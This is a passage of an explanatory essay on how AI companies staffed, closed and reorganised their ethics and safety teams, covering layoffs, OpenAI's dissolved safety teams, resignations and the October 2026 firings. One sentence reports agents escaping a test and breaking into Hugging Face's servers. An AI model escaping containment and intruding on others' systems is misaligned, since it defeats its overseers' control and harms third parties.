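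The average also covers large differences between companies. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If both figures come from the same count, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them. Even if all 170 worked at Anthropic, which was founded over safety, they would make up only 8.5% of its staff.

A safety team at a fast-growing company can easily add people while shrinking as a share of staff. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025. If 20 of the original 300 worked on safety, OpenAI would have needed 200 safety staff in 2025 to keep the same share, which is about the number it reportedly has now. If it started with more than 20, the share has fallen. There is no reliable public figure for 2021, so we can't tell whether it fell. According to Mentat, OpenAI was also reported to be planning to nearly double its workforce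 during 2026, which would require nearly 200 more safety staff to maintain the current share.

Google DeepMind may be different. The company more than tripled in size between 2021 and 2025, growing by an average of at least 32% a year. Its AGI safety team grew 39% in 2023, which suggests that the team roughly kept pace.

Job advertisements hint at where newer staff are going. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the labs' open positions in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had risen from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research of every kind made up only 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. An advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and Denain and Hutcheson warn that open positions don't describe a company's existing staff. Still, if the labs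 hire in roughly these proportions, safety researchers will become a smaller share of the workforce even as their teams grow.

Publications give a less clear picture. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries in Google DeepMind's index of papers, then used a language model to judge which were about safety. The safety share was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. Readers pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety findings on a separate website that the count missed, which could account for some or all of the fall. They also noted that labs keep secret most of the research that improves their best models, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. Finke had already called the link between the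 measurement and the real question dubious, and the results deserve little weight.

### Were the ethics teams just caught in the layoffs?

Most of the ethics teams belonged to large, established companies, and several of the teams closed during the technology industry's worst run of layoffs in years. Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and late March 2023, according to Bove. As Fortune (2023) observed of Microsoft, jobs that look redundant are an obvious target when a company wants to cut costs. A central team can easily look redundant, particularly if the company has started to put similar specialists into its product groups.

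If ethics staff had merely shared in a general contraction, they should have lost their jobs at about the same rate as everyone else.

| Company and period | Cut to the whole workforce | Cut to the ethics team |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, from November 2022 | about 75% | 17 of 18 people, or 94% |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | about 4.5% | everyone left on the team, about 7 people |
| Twitch, March 2023 | about 16% | the whole team, a handful of people |

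Company-wide layoffs explain most of the ethics team's losses at Twitter. The team lost 17 of its 18 people, and at the company's overall rate it would have lost 13 or 14. That difference is too small to show that Musk singled the team out. Twitch's ethics team lost a much larger share of its people than the rest of the company did, but the team was so small that the percentage means little.

In the memo *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* (2023), Satya Nadella announced that Microsoft would cut 10,000 jobs, less than 5% of its workforce. PBS gives that workforce as 221,000 in June 2022, which makes the rate about 4.5%. At that rate, a team of seven would most likely have lost nobody.

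That comparison is unfair to Microsoft. Companies often lay people off by closing whole units, and a unit that closes loses 100% of its staff, however small it was. A better measure is the share of all the people doing this kind of work who lost their jobs. Two months after it closed the team, Microsoft gave a partial breakdown of the "hundreds" of employees it had mentioned to reporters. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reports that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. If we add the seven back to the 129, Microsoft had laid off about 5% of its full-time responsible AI staff, almost the same as the rate for the whole company.

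By that measure, Microsoft's ethics staff were no more likely than other employees to lose their jobs in the layoffs of early 2023. But most of the team had already gone in the reorganisation of October 2022. Microsoft's workforce had grown by 36%, from 163,000, between June 2020 and June 2022. If the team of about 30 had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 41 people.

The pressure to release OpenAI's models quickly, which John Montgomery described to the team, explains the team's breakup better than a shortage of money does. Microsoft was growing when it took the team apart. The team also sat within Microsoft's AI organisation. In his memo, Nadella called AI the next great wave of computing and promised to keep hiring in strategic areas even as the company cut jobs elsewhere. The layoffs eliminated a team that Microsoft had already reduced for other reasons.

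Layoffs cannot be the general explanation, because the dates don't fit. Google removed Gebru and Margaret Mitchell well before the downturn. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, and Google its Responsible Innovation team, after layoffs had peaked. Meta did cut 13% of its workforce in 2022, but it told Bove that most members of its own Responsible Innovation team had stayed and now worked directly with product teams, which would have saved little on salaries.

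A broader version of the argument attributes the difference to the type of company rather than to the layoffs. A frontier lab that is raising money and hiring in every department will probably enlarge its safety team too. An established company whose products already earn money has less reason to expand any advisory group. On this view, an ethics team at Anthropic would have grown, and a safety team at Twitter would have lost its staff.

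The limited evidence supports part of the argument that company growth explains the difference. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, the closest thing it has to an ethics team, survived the years in which the established companies were closing theirs. xAI fits the argument less well. It has also expanded quickly and competes with the same labs, yet it reportedly has only two or three safety staff. Growth makes room for a safety team, but a company still has to decide to build one.

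### Both kinds of team in the same company

A fairer comparison would follow an ethics team and a safety team at one company, under the same chief executive and through the same downturn. Google comes closest. Its parent, Alphabet, cut more than 12,000 jobs in early 2023. Those cuts included some responsible AI staff, according to the Financial Times report that Google disputed (copied on Creatori di Futuro). Google would not say how many. Its AGI safety team grew by 39% that year.

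This is the best evidence that the two kinds of team fared differently for reasons beyond the type of company, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the teams started at very different sizes. Marian Croak's responsible AI group appears to have had about 100 researchers in 2021, while the AGI safety team had 30 to 50 people in 2024, after nearly doubling. Even if Croak's group lost people between those years, Google's ethics researchers may still have outnumbered its AGI safety researchers.

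The other weakness is that the teams worked in different parts of Google. The AGI safety team was in Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini, Google's main competitor to ChatGPT. Croak's group was in the research division. Google had good reason to expand the laboratory, so we would expect a team there to do better whatever it studied. Google DeepMind has also employed people on subjects nearer to ethics. Andrew Strait, who criticised the industry's cuts in the Financial Times article, used to be an ethics and policy researcher there. The department that contains the AGI safety team also has a group working on how AI can respect people with different values and points of view. Figures for that group would help to separate the effect of the subject from that of the laboratory, but Google DeepMind did not include any when it published its figures for AGI safety.

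Despite the team closures, Microsoft's responsible AI community grew from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023, an increase of 16.6%, according to the company's first annual transparency report on AI. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) adds that more than half of them worked on responsible AI full time. If Microsoft defined full-time staff the same way when it counted 129 in May 2023, their number rose by at least 55% in a year or less. Google DeepMind's safety team grew more slowly than that in 2023.

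Such an increase doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft hired anyone. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said in 2023 that the company would hire, assign more of its existing employees to the work full time and train others. Bloomberg Law notes that the additions included existing employees. They may also include former members of the Ethics and Society team whom Microsoft had moved to product groups. An engineer with a new title and some new duties counts towards the 400 as much as a career ethicist does.

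In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the Center for AI Policy estimated that the 400 people were equivalent to about 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. It assumed that they did the work of 300 full-time staff and used an outside estimate that Microsoft had 7,133 AI employees in March 2023. The Center considers 4% an upper limit because Microsoft had presumably hired more AI staff since then. With only the 129 full-time staff of May 2023, the share would be 1.8%.

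Those percentages are close to Olson's 3.4% for the frontier labs. The figures are imprecise and have different denominators, since hers includes every employee of the four labs and the Center's includes only Microsoft's AI staff. But they don't support the idea that the labs devoted a far larger share of their workforce to safety than Microsoft devoted to responsible AI.

Microsoft's totals for responsible AI staff can't be used to compare ethics with safety. These staff work on a wide range of subjects, and the totals don't separate those working on discrimination or privacy from those working on catastrophic risk.

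Meta broke up two ethics teams, and there is no public record that a team devoted to catastrophic risk grew in their place during those years. Nor is there any record of this at Twitter or Twitch, which also cut ethics teams. Except for Google, the companies that cut ethics teams were mostly not the ones that built safety teams, so companies were not generally closing one kind of team to pay for the other.

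OpenAI had several safety teams but no large, separate ethics team like Google's or Microsoft's whose size one could track. Most of its staff who dealt with present harms worked on product safety, where ethics and catastrophic-risk work mix.

### What is left of the contrast

It is far from clear that fewer people in the industry were working on present harms at the end of 2023 than in 2020, so the popular account that ethics staff disappeared while safety staff multiplied is too strong. About thirty people lost their jobs in the closures at Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch, while Microsoft alone says it added more than fifty people to its responsible AI work in half a year, though many of those fifty may only have changed duties.

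The contrast is more accurate for teams than for individuals. Several large companies closed ethics groups that had their own leaders and research plans and some independence from the products they assessed, while the labs created and expanded such groups for catastrophic risk. The type of company explains much of this difference. Layoffs explain less, since Microsoft reduced its ethics team while the company was growing, and Google's AGI safety team grew quickly in a year when its parent was cutting jobs.

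The companies could easily produce much better data. The most useful would be yearly headcounts for both kinds of team at one company, the size of the division each belonged to, and a record of how people who moved to product groups spent their time. Google has most of this information about its own teams, but it refused to give figures for its responsible AI staff in 2022 and again in 2023. If its AGI safety team grew no faster than the rest of Google DeepMind, and Croak's group did no worse than the rest of Google's research division, then the difference at Google would come from which division each team was in rather than what it studied.

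## What happened to the safety teams from 2024?

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three of its safety teams and divided the work of a fourth among several groups. Most of the people affected took other jobs in the company or chose to leave, so the closures resemble Meta's reorganisations more than Twitter's layoffs. Researchers also left safety jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither lab is publicly known to have closed a safety team.

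| OpenAI team | What happened | Where its people or work went |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Closed in May 2024, after both leaders resigned | About 25 people reassigned |
| AGI Readiness | Closed in October 2024, as its leader resigned | Economists to the chief economist, others to various teams |
| Preparedness | Lost one head in July 2024 and another in spring 2025 | Work divided among several teams |
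| Mission Alignment | Closed by February 2026 | Leader became "chief futurist" |

### The life of Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control an AI system smarter than all humans combined. The company admitted that it had no solution to this problem. It promised that over the following four years the work would receive 20% of the compute the company had obtained so far. Compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, is OpenAI's main expense. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher at the company.

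Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it received nothing close to 20%. They said its share came from the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reset every quarter. When the team asked for extra processors between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

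The team did finish some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, as people might one day have to control machines more capable than themselves. One source said the shortage of compute delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, because the company never explained how it would calculate the 20%. One source said the team didn't know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team should have received about 4% of the July 2023 total in its first ten months. If most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, OpenAI owed the team very little by then. But the company closed the team with more than three years of the pledge left, so even on that schedule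 it could have kept its promise only if the compute later went to similar work elsewhere in the company.

The team's position also depended on its leader's standing. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Sutskever voting in favor. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing, and Altman returned. Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it compute. Five of them said the compute shortage got worse after the failed firing, and one said the team had been short of compute from the start.

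Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike did the same within days. Sutskever made no public complaint and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and they had reached "a breaking point". He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI told the 25 or so remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

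Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint statement, which a forum reposted as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. It thanks Leike and defends the company's record, citing its public warnings about AGI, its early calls for international governance and its help in developing ways to assess AI for catastrophic risks. Altman and Brockman agreed that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model", and wanted to do this through rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models already in development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. So part of the dispute was about method, since Superalignment existed to study systems that nobody had built yet.

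Other people have provided some evidence for Leike's complaint about products. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) cites sources familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which the company launched the week Leike left.

### What do the resignations prove?

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argued that the resignations were strong evidence against OpenAI. He reasoned that the company was arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about advanced AI to work, because it had the best models to study and immense resources. Researchers who left were giving up their best chance to reduce a risk they considered deadly. He concluded that they would do so only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety.

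Salib also considered whether the team had become unnecessary and its leaders, Leike and Sutskever, were complaining because they were losing their positions. He rejected this because both men could easily have done other work at OpenAI. Leike had co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer and helped make chatbots useful, and Sutskever had helped create the company's first successful language model. Salib accepted that opinion inside OpenAI about the danger might have changed, but he thought it was reckless for the company to disband the team so soon after calling its subject a threat to humanity.

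Salib's argument is strong against the idea that Leike and Sutskever were protecting their jobs, but weaker as proof that OpenAI had abandoned safety. Sutskever had voted to remove the chief executive and lost, which was reason enough to leave. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so leaving OpenAI did not mean giving up the research. Leike's resignation does show that the person running OpenAI's alignment research no longer thought he could do it properly there. That is serious evidence, but it is one well-informed person's judgement of his employer.

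It is difficult to know how many of the others agreed with him. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred departing employees from criticising the company or mentioning the ban, and let it take back their vested shares if they did. Employees who refused to sign would also lose their shares. After Vox reported the terms, Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. But former employees who said nothing in those months may have been protecting a large part of their savings.

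### How many safety researchers left?

The best-known estimate of how many safety staff left OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined the company in 2022, worked on governance and quit in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders. That August he told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety there and only about 16 remained, a loss of nearly half. He did not think those who left had planned it together, and described "people sort of individually giving up".

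Press reports make the number plausible. Kahn counted at least eight departures by late May, including Sutskever and Leike. In August, Goldman named eight others who left after those two, among them John Schulman, another co-founder. If the two groups don't overlap, 16 people had left, close to Kokotajlo's 14. New hires or a slightly different definition of a safety researcher could account for the difference.

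Still, this count comes from one former employee, a public critic of the company, who gave it four months after leaving. It covers people working on the long-term risks of AGI and leaves out those making current models safer, though methods from the long-term work often help with current models. It isn't clear how he counted the former Superalignment staff who had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. He also had no figure for how quickly other employees were leaving, so we can't say how much of the loss was specific to safety.

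Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons either, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. He said that researchers who wanted to publish on AGI's risks felt a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial, but gave no headcount.

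Mentat's later figure of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI may reflect heavy hiring after 2024, a much broader definition of safety work, or both.

### AGI Readiness, Preparedness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage's complaint about publishing was similar to Kokotajlo's. He had been at OpenAI for more than six years and led its AGI Readiness team, which studied how the company and the rest of society should prepare for AGI. On 23 October 2024 he announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and its other members joined various teams.

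In a post about his decision, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. He also wanted to warn people about AI from outside the industry, because they often dismiss a company's warnings as hype. He thought AI companies in general cut corners on everything from biased answers to catastrophic risks, the concerns of both ethics and safety teams. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree.

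An OpenAI spokesperson said that independent research would let Brundage have a wider impact, and the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. Meyer suggested that Brundage may also have left because OpenAI had hired a series of senior policy people who took over parts of his job, and that the loss of the economists may have finally prompted him to go. Brundage did not respond to Meyer's questions. By his own account, he left partly in protest at the publishing rules and partly because he expected to be more useful elsewhere.

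The Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous abilities, lost its leaders without a public dispute. In July 2024 OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him and stepped down in spring 2025. Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had missed hands-on work after years in management and had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. OpenAI announced neither change at the time, according to the newsletter Obsolete, which reported Candela's move in April 2025.

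A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had worked closely on the new version of the company's safety framework and was excited about his new area. By then OpenAI had divided the team's work among several groups and placed decisions about safety rules under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose leadership rotates each year. The spokesperson said this would balance experience with fresh perspectives. (In 2026 OpenAI merged its safety staff into research, and accounts differ on whether Preparedness survived as a team.)

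A manager's wish to write code again is weak evidence that a company has turned against safety. Mądry's case is more worrying, because a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the board, the members included Mądry, Schulman and Lilian Weng, the company's head of safety. Less than a year later, Mądry had a different job, Weng had left for a start-up founded by Murati, and Schulman had left for Anthropic and then, in February 2025, joined the same start-up.

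OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to keep the development of AGI true to the company's founding aim of benefiting humanity. The team had seven members. Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, citing Platformer, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved it. Joshua Achiam, who led the team, said its research was "wrapping up". He became OpenAI's "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change routine.

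OpenAI's explanation is believable for a team of seven at a company that reorganises often. The team also had a broad brief, so it is a less clear example of a safety team than Superalignment was. But it was the third such team OpenAI had closed in 21 months. Even if each closure had an ordinary explanation, together they show that separate safety teams at OpenAI did not last long.

### Who left Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

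Two days before the news about Mission Alignment, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation letter. He warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and he planned to study poetry. The passages that Tech Brew quotes do not criticize any particular decision by Anthropic. The letter was a protest of a kind, but it was much more general than Leike's and is little help in judging how Anthropic treated its safety teams.

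Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, a non-profit that independently evaluates AI systems, gives a more useful explanation. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He writes that the problem "is not about one particular company". He says many of his former colleagues feel caught between continuing to build dangerous systems and letting less careful people take their place. Benton wanted outsiders to be able to check the labs, and he thought the public and politicians would not support limits on AI progress while they could not see it. He does not report that Anthropic under-resourced his team or stopped it from publishing.

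Josh Engels left Google DeepMind around the same time, also to do independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

The most widely read resignation of 2026 came from someone outside the safety teams. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Coxon had worked for three years at the two companies on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). His departure shows that the fear of catastrophe had spread beyond the safety teams,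 but it is little evidence of how companies treated those teams.

Meta and xAI provide even less evidence, because they had few safety staff to lose. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, was among the prominent researchers who thought the fear of catastrophic risk was overhyped. xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left in February 2026, by which time half the founding members had gone. Their farewells were friendly, although Elon Musk implied he had pushed them out. Neither gave safety as a reason for leaving in the posts Tech Brew describes.

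### A resignation over a military contract

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 because Google had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. He describes this in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Early that year, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner feared this would permit mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted terms similar to Google's.

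Google had once ruled out such work in its 2018 AI principles, which barred AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed both bans in February 2025, about a year after it broke up the Responsible Innovation team that had applied them. Both the bans and the team were gone by the time the Pentagon approached Google, though no public evidence connects the two decisions.

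Turner tried to change the decision from inside. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to oversee them, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner. Turner believed Google would ignore the loss of a hundred ordinary engineers but not the loss of a star, so he focused on Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who had defended the company's handling of Timnit Gebru's departure in 2020. Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes a petition to Dean that gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two.

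Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner also wanted him to threaten to resign, and guesses that he never did. Google signed the contract in April. Dean left the company that summer, but Turner acknowledges that no public information links his departure to the contract.

Turner's account is first-hand on his own actions but much weaker on what executives said to one another. His reason for leaving is clear, and it doesn't fit the division between present and future harms. He worked on alignment, a long-term problem, but resigned over what a government might deliberately do with existing AI. An ethics team could have raised the same objection, and Google's ethics team once had a written rule to support it.

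Other people outside safety teams resigned for similar reasons. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer who had worked on AI for electricity grids, left in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned in March over that company's Pentagon agreement. OpenAI told NPR that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (Michigan Public, 2026).

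### The firings at OpenAI in October 2026

Until 2026, most of the safety staff who left OpenAI did so by choice. In autumn 2026, the company fired three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July, when a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

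The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Journal attributed them to an allegation that the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI has given the same general explanation throughout. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and described a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the decision to METR or to the Hugging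 Face incident, and it has not published the details.

The three researchers deny wrongdoing, and each describes the case differently:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account the company had given her access so that she could help with recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked.
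- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In the letter, published on 8 October and addressed to OpenAI's safety committees, the three denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site that had published an article about how well the company could monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict METR's access, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

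Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. OpenAI holds most of the evidence and has not released it, while the researchers have an interest in denying misconduct. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because a company can sincerely consider something a breach even if the researcher saw it as a normal part of working with an outside auditor. Korbak's case depends on what he sent to METR and whether the rules allowed it, and neither side has made those facts public.

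In an earlier case of the same kind, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Superalignment, in 2024, mainly for leaking information, according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*. The alleged leak was a document of ideas that he had shared with outside researchers. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him because of a memo he had written about the company's security. Google also cited its security rules when it fired Margaret Mitchell during the conflict over Gebru.

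The resemblance doesn't show that any of these accusations were false. People who criticise a company, or work with its auditors, handle sensitive material and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so even fair enforcement of the rules would catch them more often. But confidentiality rules also give a company a convenient way to remove a critic, so it matters that, as far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not shared its evidence with anyone independent.

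OpenAI also fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 over an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. Her case is harder to classify than the others, but her concerns were about present harms, which are closer to the ethics teams' work than to the study of catastrophic risk.

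### Is this mainly an OpenAI story?

Safety staff left in different ways and for different reasons, and the table sorts the main cases. Some people appear twice, because a researcher can resign in protest and then join a rival.

| Kind of exit | OpenAI | Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation in protest | Leike, Kokotajlo, Brundage in part | Turner, Sharma in general terms, Benton in part |
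| Move to a rival lab or new company | Leike, Schulman, Weng, Sutskever | None among the cases here |
| Move to independent work | Brundage | Benton, Engels |
| Reassignment | About 25 people from Superalignment, the rest of AGI Readiness, Mądry, Candela, Achiam | None among the cases here |
| Dismissal | Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Wang, Balesni | None among the cases here |

On this evidence, the closures of safety teams and the dismissals happened mainly at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team was growing quickly in the year OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and Anthropic was hiring people who had left OpenAI. OpenAI's board, unlike those of the other companies, had also tried and failed to remove the chief executive, citing a lack of trust in him, and the co-leader of OpenAI's best-known safety team had backed the attempt.

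The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. OpenAI gave its safety teams names and announced some of them with public promises, so reporters noticed when the teams closed. A lab that kept its safety researchers in ordinary research groups could reassign them without outsiders knowing. AI companies also commonly lose well-known researchers. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) describes departures that raise doubts about whether Alphabet can stay at the forefront of AI.

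Nearly all of the prominent resignations in protest in 2024 were at OpenAI, but in 2026 they came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well. The complaints also changed. Leike said that his own company was neglecting his team, while Benton blamed a race that no single lab could safely leave, and Turner blamed a contract that several companies had signed in some form. Benton may be right that competition makes every lab spend too little on safety, but resignations are a poor test of that. It would be better to track how much compute and staff each lab gives to safety from year to year, though in the one case where a lab promised a figure, the team's own members could not find out how to calculate it.

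## Does the work continue when a central team is dissolved?

When Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI reorganised their ethics and safety teams, each said the work would continue among the people who build its products or models. Moving a central team's people or duties into product or research teams is called embedding. If embedded specialists achieve as much as the old teams did, the closures did little harm, and the number of teams a company closes is a poor guide to how seriously it takes the risks.

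### The same explanation at three companies

After the reorganisation of October 2022, John Montgomery told Microsoft's Ethics and Society team that it was "evolving". In a recording obtained by Platformer, he said that more of the energy would go into individual product teams, while the "central hub" was "devolving its abilities and responsibilities". Microsoft closed the rest of the team five months later.

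Meta moved its Responsible AI team into product and infrastructure groups in November 2023 and likewise said the work would continue there.

OpenAI's version in July 2026 concerned research teams rather than product teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Wired's Zeff that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development, with an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

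The companies used the same argument for different changes. Microsoft and Meta moved people out of a team and spread them across the company. OpenAI's July change put its safety teams under a new leader but did not dissolve them, so the specialists could still work together.

Speed played a part at both Microsoft and OpenAI. Montgomery had cited the hurry to release OpenAI's models. Chen wrote to staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them closer together, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety", and presented closer integration as a way to help solve the problem. A company that only wanted fewer delays could say the same, so the stated reasons don't show whether the work survived.

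### The case for embedding

Specialists who work beside developers can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, in Tom's Guide, explains that a safety team that arrives at the end of development may find faults, but by then the developers have made many of the decisions that shaped the model.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had a related difficulty in 2022 with Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Researchers found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images that were nearly impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team's memo proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where people could buy the work of artists they searched for. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries that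 October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

Both statements may be true. The central team could only advise, and other people decided how much of its advice to use. A specialist inside the image group might have had more influence on the design, or lost the same argument earlier.

Advice also has to take a form that developers can use. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Layoffs in Responsible AI Teams*, by a security specialist who used to work at Microsoft, suggests that ethics researchers and software developers were badly matched. Developers divide their work into bugs, tickets and other tasks that someone can complete, and "stop and reflect" doesn't fit that format. He argues that a team must decide what to do about potential problems as well as identify them. He wanted to know what would count as a "stop-ship bug" in a machine-learning model,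 a fault serious enough to delay its release.

Research supports the complaint about vague advice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 100 found that the available rules and tools were too general for the product or the stage of development. In one survey of over 1,000 senior executives, companies struggled to apply published guidelines because the guidelines did not match the steps they followed to build their systems.

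There is also a moral argument that a separate ethics department lets everyone else ignore ethics. Chloé Bakalar made it while she was OpenAI's head of ethics. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that she told a conference audience that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that colleagues shouldn't come only to people like her. "There should never just be one person who serves as the moral centre", she said. She was arguing for sharing the work she led, which doesn't imply that a company can do without a specialist.

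### The case against

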